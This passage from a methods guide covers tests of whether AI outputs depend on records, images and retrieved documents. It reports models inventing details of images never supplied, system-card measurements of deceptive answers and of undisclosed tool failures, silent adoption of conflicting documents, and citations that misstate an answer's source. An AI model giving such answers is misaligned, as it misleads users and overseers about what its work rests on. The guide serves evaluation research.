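| Over 80% | 100 | +4 points | −76 points |
| All claims | 200 | +26 points | −52 points |

The "lost" record alone makes the last group seem to depend little on the evidence, but the "delivered" record shows that it depends heavily. Testing in both directions matters most when the agent's prior is strong.

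The tester should sort the claims using one set of blind runs and measure the effect against a separate set. Suppose the agent approves a certain claim half the time. It has a one-in-eight chance of rejecting that claim in all three blind runs used for sorting, which would put the claim in the lowest group. In later runs, the agent would still approve the claim about half the time. If the sorting runs were also the baseline, this apparent rise would look like an effect of the record.

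In another of Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model read a biography and judged whether the person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse") by about 0.5. But swapping genders changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, because the model was usually very confident.

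### Showing that an output does not depend on the evidence

A non-significant test is not evidence of independence. Suppose a tester runs 60 pairs, and six approvals become rejections while three rejections become approvals. Approvals fall by an estimated 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 15-point fall. The result isn't significant, but the data are also consistent with a 15-point fall.

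To support a claim of "no dependence", the tester first chooses an *equivalence margin*, the largest effect that would be too small to matter. The confidence interval for the effect must then lie entirely within that margin. By convention this is a 90% interval, which amounts to testing each end of the margin at the 5% level. Suppose the shop's margin is 5 points and the tester runs 1,000 pairs, of which 30 change to rejections and 20 to approvals. The estimated fall in the approval rate is 1 point, and the interval runs from a 0.2-point rise to a 2.2-point fall. This is well within the margin, so the tester can report that any average effect is probably smaller than 5 points.

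A suitable margin depends on the purpose. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) counted an edit to a prompt as having an effect if it changed the rate of a behavior by at least 50 points, and no effect if it changed the rate by at most 15. These thresholds work for sorting clear cases, but a shop would probably care about a 15-point change in refunds. Researchers who set no margin can still report how large an effect they could have missed, as Khan and Bhuyan do when they put the limit for their null result at about 7 points.

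The interval also covers only the average effect, which can be zero even when the record changes many decisions. To rule out such changes, the tester also needs to set an upper bound on the excess over the rerun baseline. Even a one-point excess could mean a 10-point shift on every claim.

Finally, the procedure needs one check for false alarms and another for missed effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference it reports is a false alarm. Yang and colleagues also ran a positive control, a test with an effect that should be obvious. They swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, and their two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers. For the refund agent, the tester could ask what status the record shows before and after the edit.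 If the answer stays the same, the edited record may never have reached the model.

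## Testing whether answers depend on images

Suppose the shop also lets customers attach photos. A customer writes that a mug arrived cracked and attaches a picture of it, and the refund agent approves the claim. The agent may have relied on the crack in the photo, or it may approve almost any claim that mentions a crack. To find out, the tester changes the picture but not the customer's message.

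| Run | Picture | What a changed answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted | The customer's photo | Nothing yet, because this is the baseline |
| Blind | None | Having a picture mattered |
| Unrelated image | A photo of a bicycle | Having this picture mattered, or the mismatch put the agent off |
| Minimal edit | The same photo with the crack painted out | The crack mattered |
| Contradiction of common knowledge | A mug with three handles | The picture can override what the model expects |

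The last run needs a separate question, such as "How many handles does this mug have?", because a cracked mug doesn't contradict anything the model has learned.

If the agent also approves the claim without seeing the photo, the message alone was enough for an approval, but the agent may still use every photo it receives. If it approves after the tester paints out the crack, the tester can ask "Is this mug cracked?" about both versions of the photo as a positive control. If the agent answers correctly both times, it can detect the crack, so its approval didn't depend on the crack.

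In the first large datasets of questions about photographs, from the mid-2010s, a model could score well by learning which answers went with which wording. For example, "tennis" was the most common answer to questions beginning "What sport is". The second version of the best-known dataset, VQA, paired questions with two similar photos that needed different answers, which is close to a minimal edit but uses real pictures.

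### Answers about images that nobody attached

Asadi and colleagues call it a *mirage* when a model describes an image it never received and expresses no doubt. They compiled Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds and handwriting. They gave models the questions with no images or extra instructions. All the models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

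The invented details were often precise. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini-3-Pro counted exactly 98 people in a missing photo of a crowd. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the common answers, but diseases were more common overall, and they included heart attacks and skin cancer that would need urgent treatment. (These prompts stated that one image was attached, so the model had been misinformed as well as left without a picture.)

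The *mirage rate* is the share of answers that a judge, GPT-5, does not flag as mentioning a missing image or expressing uncertainty. A vague reply that neither describes a picture nor admits that one is missing therefore counts as a mirage. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* checked two automatic judges against people and found that both overestimated the overall mirage rate. Its judges and data differed from those behind the Phantom-0 figures, so the size of any error in the Phantom-0 figures is unknown.

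Mirage rates depend heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%. Models detected missing images more often in the companies' chat interfaces than through their APIs, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that advantage.

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models on a set that includes unrelated, blank and noisy images. Adding a separate program that compares the picture with the question before releasing an answer cut the rate to 7.5%. Such a filter would catch the bicycle photo in the mug case, but not an agent that receives the right photo and ignores it.

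The mirage rate has the same limit. It measures how often a model fails to report that a picture is missing, but a model could fail every time and still use every picture it receives. The rate is useful to an overseer worried about failed uploads, but checking whether a model ignores photos requires runs in which the photo is present and altered.

### Developers' tests with missing inputs

Some developers run similar tests before releasing a model and publish the results in a system card, a document about the model's safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes removing every image from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and measuring the rate of deceptive answers. The rate was 0.87 for the older model o3 and 0.09 for GPT-5's reasoning version. In a second test, where the browsing tool returned errors, the rate was 0.61 for o3 and 0.11 for GPT-5's reasoning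 version.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on this kind of problem by removing important content from requests, disabling tools, and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. The results show that the training worked on tests much like the training tasks, but they are weaker evidence of whether the model would notice, for example, a photo that had only partly loaded.

The improvement did not carry over cleanly to later models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

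| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |

The card explains that some prompts had strict requirements such as "Only output an integer", and that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over declining to answer. The table supports only part of that explanation. Relaxing the format cut GPT-5.2's rate by about 35 percentage points, but that still left it 20 points above the rate for GPT-5.1, which the format barely affected. The rise from 0.09 (9%) to 34% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 may also be partly due to a change of measure, because these figures count attempts to answer, whereas the earlier card counted responses classed as deceptive.

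A refund agent that may reply only "approve" or "reject" has the same problem, because it cannot report that the photo never arrived. The tester should run the blind condition in the shop's actual reply format, then again with "photo missing" as a permitted reply. If the second version removes most of the unsupported approvals, changing the format is the easiest fix.

Later cards contain related results, but they are harder to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model was worse than GPT-5.2 at seeking context on health questions when information might be missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of how often the model's final message fails to disclose that the search tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was ten times GPT-6 Astra's. On a slightly updated version of the test, it was nearly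 16 times GPT-6 Sol's. A ratio of ten could mean 50% against 5% or 1% against 0.1%, and these would have very different consequences for a shop.

### What blind accuracy shows

Asadi and colleagues also ran six benchmarks without their images or videos. They define the *mirage score* as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. Four leading models each had an average mirage score of 70% to 80% across the benchmarks. Average scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the high end.

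Part of any blind score comes from guessing. If $b$ is blind accuracy, $s$ is sighted accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing, a fairer ratio is

$$\frac{b - c}{s - c}.$$

The paper's counts allow this correction for GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, which cover university subjects, medicine and microscopy:

| Benchmark | Options | Blind | Sighted | Mirage score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
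| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MicroVQA | 5 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |

The corrected ratios are still high. The text of these questions evidently contains a great deal of information about the answers.

Guessing also weakens another finding in the paper, that blind accuracy exceeded the gain from adding images for every model and benchmark. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model guessing at random without the images would get half of them right, so adding the images could raise its accuracy by at most 50 percentage points. Its blind accuracy would then match or exceed the gain however well it used the images.

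The paper's own counts also conflict with that finding. In those counts, Gemini-3-Pro answers 32.1% of MicroVQA questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, its blind accuracy is 37.9% and its gain is 39.9 points. The counts may come from separate runs, or the paper may list the models in the wrong order. Swapping the counts for Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.1 would remove the conflict. It would also lower GPT-5.1's blind accuracy on MicroVQA to 32.1% and its corrected ratio to 29%, so the table above is provisional.

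Even an accurate blind score shows only that a model can answer the questions without images, not that it ignores images when it has them. According to the listed figures, GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA was 17.7 points higher with images. By Tian and Pearl's limits, the images could have changed whether its answer was right on between 18% and 95% of the questions. Comparing its answers to each question with and without the image would narrow this range, and editing the images would test whether the model uses them on questions it gets right both ways. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

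They do go further in suggesting a diagnostic test, arguing that a system whose answers don't change when the image is removed is by definition not basing its reasoning on the image. That is true only if some of the images call for a different answer from the one the system would give without them. If every customer who reports a crack sends a photo of a cracked mug, an agent that checks the photos and one that never sees them will both approve every claim. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which looks for signs of mirages inside a model, also labels answers by comparing runs with and without the image, but calls the label a proxy.

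#### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues got their most extreme result on ReXVQA, a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They trained a small, text-only language model (3 billion parameters) on 100,000 of the public questions with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test set, it outscored all the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the answers before this training.

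This is strong evidence against using ReXVQA scores to measure how well a system reads X-rays, but weak evidence about how the other systems reached their answers. The small model had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and could learn patterns in how the right and wrong options were written. The radiologists had no such practice. A leading image model might have reached its lower score by reading the X-rays, by using a few of the same patterns, or both.

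Removing images sometimes lowers a model's score substantially. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mr.LHDR*, built 102 research tasks that each include at least one piece of evidence other than text, such as a logo or map. A model earned credit for a correct intermediate conclusion only if it had also established the conclusions on which that one depends. Supplying the images raised one model's score from 21.6% to 34.2%, a gain of 12.6 points (95% interval 6.9 to 18.9). Early images matter more under this scoring because a model that misidentifies a phone at the start, for example, also loses credit for the later steps that depend on it.

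### Telling the model that the image is missing

In a blind run, the tester can remove the image without telling the model or tell it that the image is missing. Benchmark designers often tell the model and ask it to guess, to find questions that can be answered without the image. Asadi and colleagues compared the two methods with GPT-5.1. In the guessing version, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess with a reason.

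Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 did better without the notice in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. Asking a model to guess can therefore understate how many questions it can answer from the text alone.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model has two modes, and that it uses hidden patterns when it behaves as though an image exists but not when it guesses. That may be right, but the result could have other explanations. The notice contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still told the model to answer from the image. An invitation to guess might also make a model reason less carefully. Testing this would require a third version of the prompt that mentions the missing image but asks for the most accurate possible answer, and the comparison would need more than one model.

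The prompt wording also complicates the unprompted runs. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the prompts told models that they "MUST select exactly one answer", which left them little room to decline. Some prompts also named the benchmark, and Gemini-3-Pro scored higher on two benchmarks when they did. This suggests familiarity with published questions, which wouldn't help a model with a customer's new photo.

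For the refund agent, the unprompted run correctly imitates a failed upload, because nobody tells the agent that the photo is missing. To measure how much the message alone reveals about the correct answer, the tester should run both versions and use the higher accuracy.

### Filtering out questions that don't need the image

If many questions are answerable blind, an obvious response is to delete them. Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean:

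1. Run every model in the comparison on the benchmark without images.
2. Delete each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the benchmark's patterns and delete what it gets right as well.
4. Run the models on the remaining questions with images.

They applied it to three models and three benchmarks, leaving out the optional third step. About a quarter of the questions survived.

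| | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions kept | 428 of 1,730 | 514 of 2,000 | 240 of 1,042 |
| GPT-5.1, before and after | 76.0% → 67.1% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 61.5% → 15.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% → 72.8% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% → 68.2% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 63.5% → 22.1% |

The MMMU-Pro column is good evidence that the models use images. GPT-5.1 got all 428 remaining questions wrong without the images, but got about 287 right when it was given them. Guessing again would have produced only about 107 correct answers.

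The MicroVQA column seems to show the opposite, partly because B-Clean deletes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck along with those that can be answered from the text. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.8^3 = 49\%$ of questions, and the filter would delete all of those even if their text contained no clue. Real models share many biases, so their guesses overlap and fewer questions would be deleted by luck, but the 77% that B-Clean removed from MicroVQA is still an overestimate of how many can be answered from text.

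GPT-5.1's 15.4% on the filtered set is 37 correct answers, while random guessing would give about 48. The shortfall is small enough to be bad luck. The filter would also produce a shortfall, because it keeps questions on which the models favor a wrong option when they can't see the images. A model that ignored images and always repeated the answer it gave without them would score 0% on the filtered set, whatever its score on the full set. If images only sometimes change a model's answer, its score on the filtered set can easily fall below chance. Questions with a mistaken answer key also tend to remain after filtering, since no model is likely to give the keyed answer.

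The filter also removes evidence that a particular model used its images. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images and at most 456 without, so the images turned at least 185 wrong answers into right ones. Only 37 of those questions are in the filtered set. B-Clean deleted the other 148 or more because one of the Gemini models had answered them correctly without images. Deleting them makes sense for ranking the three models on the same questions, and the rankings did change on two of the benchmarks. But a tester auditing one system should keep every question and compare that system's own answers with and without images. Asadi and colleagues likewise say that the filtered scores are relative and shouldn't be compared with those of models outside the evaluated group.

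Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid much of the selection problem in *Moground* by filtering questions with different models from the ones they test. They had a strong model write multiple-choice questions about a captioned image so that the answer appeared only in the image or only in the caption. A second strong model then answered each question from the image, from the caption, and from both. A question counted as needing the image if the second model was right with the image alone and with both, but wrong with the caption alone. Requiring the model to answer correctly when it has the image also removes many questions with a bad answer key.

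The checks discarded 74.5% of the candidates. Two people reviewed 250 of the surviving questions and confirmed that at least 96.8% could be answered from only one of the two sources. The seven models under test scored at chance on the image questions when given only the captions, which is the result a fair filter should produce.

When a model is shown the image and answers such a question wrongly, the reason can no longer be that the image was irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues used these questions to look for distraction, where a model answers correctly from the image but switches to a wrong answer when an irrelevant caption is added. The best model was distracted on 3.4% of the questions it could answer from the image, and the worst on 13.6%. Replacing the caption with other text of the same length always lowered the rate, so the distraction came partly from the caption's content, not just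 from the longer prompt.

### Images that contradict expectations

Testers don't need to find questions without textual clues if they edit the image so that the clues point to the wrong answer. Suppose an edited image shows a dog with five legs and the tester asks how many legs it has. Without the image, the model will almost certainly answer "four". If it answers "five" when given the image, the image changed its answer. Zhou and colleagues list several benchmarks that use such images.

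If a model says that a dog pictured with five legs has four, it may be relying on its prior, or it may be unable to count legs reliably. The tester can add a picture of an invented five-legged object, for which the model has no strong expectation about the number of legs. If the model counts that object's legs correctly but still says the dog has four, the prior is the likelier cause. The dog's extra leg also has to be clear to a person, since a model could reasonably mistake a badly drawn leg for a shadow or a tail.

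Testers can learn more by giving a model images and text that disagree and varying how reliable each source is. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) did this with six models. The models shifted towards the more reliable source, but only 11% to 82% as strongly as an ideal reasoner would, and many answers copied the text.

Researchers can also leave the image unchanged and remove detail inside the model. In *The Cost of Language*, Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's internal representation of each image patch with the nearest of 256 typical ones, which keeps the general kind of content but discards fine differences. Accuracy on visual tasks fell by an average of 6.5 points across seven models, compared with 25.9 points when they did the same to the text after the image. That text included the question and the answer options,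 so the larger drop doesn't prove that the models gave more weight to text than to images. The drop from changing the image representations also depended on where in the model they were changed. In an exploratory test, it was 22% just after the image encoder and 2% by the sixteenth layer of the language model.

### Inputs that a system has learned to ignore

A system's output can also depend on the image and not on the text. Xie and Alanwar tested robot controllers that receive a camera image and a written instruction. In a scene where only the instruction identified the task, one controller followed the instruction on 97% of trials. In scenes where the layout of the objects also identified the task, swapping the instruction had no effect, and the controller followed the new one on 0% of trials. A single controller trained on both kinds of scene scored 98% and 0% on the same two tests.

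This neglect of the instruction shows only when the instruction and the layout conflict. Ordinary runs would not have revealed it, because in them the two agree. A blind run, which removes the instruction, wouldn't settle the matter either, because the layout still identifies the task.

The result varied with the system. π0.5, a controller from another family, followed the swapped instruction on 28% of the same trials and completed neither task on 42%. A flip rate would count those failures together with the trials where it followed the swapped instruction, although the robot's behavior in most of the failures was probably just confused.

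Xie and Alanwar argue that this happens because training gives a system little reason to learn from an input that adds nothing to the others. The same thing happened in reverse when they added a visual tag identifying the task to every training image. The controller never learned to use the tag because the instructions were already enough to fit the training data. Audio models can take a similar shortcut by answering some questions about a speaker's voice from the words alone. A tester could check for this by changing only the voice, for example by having an angry speaker and a calm one read the same sentence.

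## Testing whether answers depend on retrieved documents

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search system finds documents related to a question and adds them to a language model's prompt. The model then writes an answer from them, often citing a document by number after each statement.

A model may cite a document that supports a statement even though it produced the statement from memory. Wallat and colleagues call such a citation *post-rationalized* and list two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. First, if the relevant fact in the cited document changes, the statement should change too, or the model should reach it in another way. Second, adding irrelevant documents shouldn't change which document is cited if the answer stays the same.

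### Running the test

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant how long they have to return headphones. The search system supplies five passages from the shop's policies, and the assistant answers "30 days [2]". Passage 2 does give a 30-day limit, but many shops have the same limit, so the model might have given that answer without the passages.

| Run | What to look for in the answer | What to look for in the citation |
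|---|---|---|
| No passages | "30 days" means the prior is enough | Any citation is invented |
| All five passages | Baseline | Baseline |
| Passage 2 deleted | "30 days" means the prior or another passage is enough | It should disappear or move to a passage that supports the answer |
| "30" changed to "45" in passage 2 | "45 days" means the answer followed the passage | It should still point to passage 2 if the answer is "45 days" |

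The answer and the citation need separate scores because either can change without the other. After an edit changes "30 days" to "45 days" in passage 2, the output should be "45 days [2]". An output of "30 days [2]" cites passage 2 for a figure it no longer contains, and "45 days [4]" uses the figure from passage 2 but cites passage 4.

*Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models without documents on 3,869 benchmark questions. DeepSeek matched the reference answer exactly on 36.65% of them and Qwen3-32B on 18.58%. The paper takes the lower figure as confirmation that Qwen3-32B's correct answers depend on the evidence it receives. That is reasonable for the questions Qwen3-32B fails without documents, but the test doesn't show whether its answers to the other 18.58% depend on the documents when it has them.

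Deleting documents one at a time can reveal influences that the citations miss. In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model correctly answered that Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and cited exactly the documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. Deleting one of the cited documents had little effect, but deleting any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the set of citations. Because a change in citations alone counted as an effect, the example doesn't show that all seven uncited documents influenced the answer itself.

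Asking the model which document mattered is a poor substitute for deleting documents and measuring the effect. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) compared the two with Llama-3.1-70B on 200 questions. In only 26% of cases, the model picked the document whose deletion most changed its probability of answering "yes".

### The planting probe

Wallat and colleagues tested their second condition with a *planting probe*:

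1. The model answers a question from several passages and cites them.
2. The tester copies a few words from one of its statements into a passage that the model didn't cite for that statement. The passage it did cite stays in the prompt.
3. The model answers again, and the tester checks whether the citation has moved to the altered passage.

The test used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer trained to give answers with citations. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of runs when the words were added to a random document, 57% when they were added to a relevant document it hadn't cited, and 55% when they were added to one it had cited for something else. These figures exclude runs in which the original statement didn't reappear, roughly a third of the total. For example, the 12% is 116 of 936 runs, which would fall to 8.6% if all 1,344 runs were counted.

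Khan and Bhuyan repeated the probe on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and counted every run. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. After the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary.

#### The no-planting control

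Khan and Bhuyan's main addition was a *no-planting control*, a run with the same passages but without the copied words. They subtract the control's citation rate from the planted rate to get what they call the attributable rate. The table shows their results for the base model on four question sets.

| Where the words went | NQ | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but uncited passage, attributable | 14.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
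| Passage from a different question, attributable | 10.8% | 4.4% | 7.6% | 2.1% |
| Passage cited for another sentence, raw | 84.1% | 78.9% | 82.0% | 89.6% |
| Passage cited for another sentence, attributable | −15.9 points | −21.1 points | −18.0 points | −10.4 points |

The raw rates in the third row are weaker evidence of bad citations than they appear. The researchers picked passages that the original answer already cited somewhere, then counted whether the new answer cited them anywhere. This selection made the rate 100% even without planting.

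The negative rates in the last row need the same caution. A rate that starts at 100% can only fall, so any edit that disturbed the answer would have produced a negative number, regardless of the words it added. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the effect in this variant became positive, at 10.6 to 19.7 points.

The first row has the opposite problem. Its control rate is zero by construction, because the researchers chose passages that the original answer didn't cite, and removing the planted words restores the original prompt. The rate can therefore only rise, and adding any four words to a relevant passage might change some citations. A sham edit, such as adding four words from the answer to another question, could test this.

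The second row is better evidence that the copied words matter. An out-of-place passage attracted a citation in only 17 of 7,625 control runs across all models, so disruption alone is unlikely to explain rates of up to 10.8%.

#### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also compared the base model with three search agents (Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search) that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded answers that matched a reference and, for R-Search, also rewarded search steps. The rewards did not depend on citations.

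When every model was given the same five passages, the training brought no detectable improvement. On NQ, the base model's citations followed the planted words 14.0% of the time, and the three agents' citations did so 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of the time. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the base model on any question set. R-Search did worse than the base model on all four sets, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth, where its rate was 5.9%. The agents couldn't run their own searches in this test, so the training might still affect how they cite documents they have found themselves.

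#### What a moved citation proves

A moved citation shows that citations can follow surface wording, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. In the Joker example, the model may have taken Ledger's name from the passage about him both times, or produced it from what it learned in training. Khan and Bhuyan also mention a more charitable reading, since the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and after the edit the cartoon summary did contain some of the claim's words.

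A citation that stays the same doesn't prove that the answer came from the cited passage either. To test the answer and the citation together, a tester could change "30" to "45" in the shop's passage 2 and add the words "you can return headphones within" to passage 4. An answer of "45 days [4]" would show that the model took the number from passage 2 but cited the wrong passage.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) offers a possible reason for such errors. Van Dort and Heuss copied internal activity in Llama-3.1-8B between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on whether a name in the question matched one in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest factors. Citing may therefore happen partly in parallel with answering, at least for the short factual questions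 they used.

### Setting documents against memory

To find out whether an answer came from a document, the tester has to change the information in the document. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) did this by replacing the name that answers a question. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917.

Such *entity-substitution tests* have given very different results, which *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept the memorized answer 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluently written false passages and found that models followed them 96% of the time. Chen and colleagues (2022) supplied 50 to 100 passages per question and saw memorized answers in fewer than 3.6% of cases. *Three Regimes* attributes the differences to the quality and amount of evidence.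 Training may also have contributed, since the 2021 study tested models that had already trained on the original versions of the questions.

The swaps can also go wrong. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) notes that they can break a passage's grammar. In one example from Ju and colleagues, the new correct answer is "Sri Lanka", but the edited passage still says that the rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives, so a model that read it correctly would be scored as having ignored it.

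Another approach compares a model's accuracy on real documents with its accuracy on invented ones, which it can't have memorized. *MemoReason* (2026) argues that separate sets of questions may differ in difficulty, so it pairs real documents with invented ones that have the same structure.

#### How often memory wins

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, applied the method to numbers, mostly dates. They chose a number that appeared in both the passages and the model's answer, changed it throughout the passages, and asked again. They classed the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the new number, and from memory if it repeated the old one. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest to 13.3% in the largest. It was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, almost twice the rate for the Qwen model of similar size.

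These rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Large changes are easier to notice and reject, so small ones give the better estimate of how often a model answers without using its documents. (Whether it ought to reject a surprising document is a separate question.)

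In an early version of the test, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could read "2016 Summer Olympics" in the title above a passage that now said 2029. After they fixed this and dropped cases where the question itself contained the number, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%. On QAMPARI, it fell from 16.2% to 2.4%.

Some answers don't fit either category. In about a quarter of its runs, Qwen2.5-14B gave the new number but objected to it. For example, it wrote that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029 and added that the dates seemed unusually high. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

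Citations did not reveal whether an answer came from the passages or from memory. The four larger models included a citation in 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as in their answers from the passages. When the passages said that the Seljuk Empire began in 1866, one model answered 1037, the true date, and cited two of the passages.

Abbas and colleagues then tried to detect such answers with models that judge whether a passage supports a claim, but these did no better than chance. For Qwen2.5-7B, the main judge gave answers from memory a higher average support score than answers from the passages (0.329 against 0.214), even though none of the 35 contradicted answers had its number in the cited text. They attribute this to the model picking a passage that agrees with its memory. That explanation fits ordinary use, where memory and document usually agree, but the edited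 passages contradict the answers, so the judges probably failed here because they are bad at comparing numbers.

Newer and larger models mostly follow the document. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, and they adopted the document's answer in most cases on every dataset except one, whose claims were openly false. The GPT and Claude models kept their own answers most often. The most common pattern was *silent adoption*, in which the model followed the conflicting document without mentioning the conflict. Such answers depend on the document, but a user would have no hint that the model's training pointed to a different answer. The models were misled most on the dataset where they flagged conflicts least.

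### Estimating each passage's contribution

Swapping facts requires the tester to know which fact matters. Random deletion can search a long prompt for the parts that matter, and it needs no edited text. In ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, the software takes an answer that the model has already given, deletes a random half or so of the sentences in the documents, and records how probable the same answer now is. After repeating this many times, it fits a linear regression:

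$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_j.$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ remains and 0 if it is deleted, and $f(v)$ is the probability of the original answer given the sentences that remain. The weight $w_j$ is sentence $j$'s score. Suppose the answer has a probability of 90% with the full text and one sentence has a weight of 3. Deleting that sentence lowers the log-odds from about 2.2 to −0.8, a probability of about 31%.

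The regression uses Lasso, which sets most weights to exactly zero. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and it keeps the number of runs low. One example with 98 sentences needed 32 runs with random deletions, while deleting each sentence separately would have taken 98. In each run, the model only has to score an existing answer instead of writing a new one, but the tester needs access to the model's probabilities.

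To check the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the top-ranked sentences and measured how far the answer's probability fell. They also tested how well the weights predicted the order of results for new random deletions. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller instead measured task accuracy in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026). With Llama 3 8B, keeping only ContextCite's top three segments preserved 63% of the benefit of the full text, and removing them lost 50% of it.

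Trinh and colleagues also trained models on some of the material that later appeared in the prompt, and the rankings changed considerably. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between ContextCite's rankings before and after training was 0.42, where 1 means identical, and three other methods scored between 0.36 and 0.43. Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. That criticism is fair for a measure of support, but a lower score may be correct for a measure of dependence, since a model that has learned a fact depends less on the passage. A low score could mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content, and running the model without documents helps to distinguish the two.

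Deletion and substitution can also disagree about the same answer. Abbas and colleagues tested whether ContextCite could identify the answers that their number swaps had classed as coming from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.507, where 0.5 is chance, though the estimate is rough because there were only 35 such answers. The model could produce 220 of the tested claims without any documents, yet it followed the edited passage on 191 of them. For such a claim, deleting the passage may change nothing while editing it changes the answer. Both results are correct because one test compares the original passage with no passage and the other compares it with an edited passage.

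Several later methods need less computation or give finer detail. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up one-at-a-time deletion, partly by substituting a smaller model, but loses some accuracy. *TokenShapley* (2025) scores individual tokens and roughly matches ContextCite on news summaries. *MaxShapley* (2025) estimates each source's average contribution across different combinations of sources. On one benchmark, a standard sampling method needed at least 15 times as many tokens for similar quality. MaxShapley uses fewer tokens because it has a language model judge the sources instead of repeatedly rewriting the answer with some of them removed. Its scores are therefore closer to a measure of support than of dependence.

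### Search agents that already know the answer

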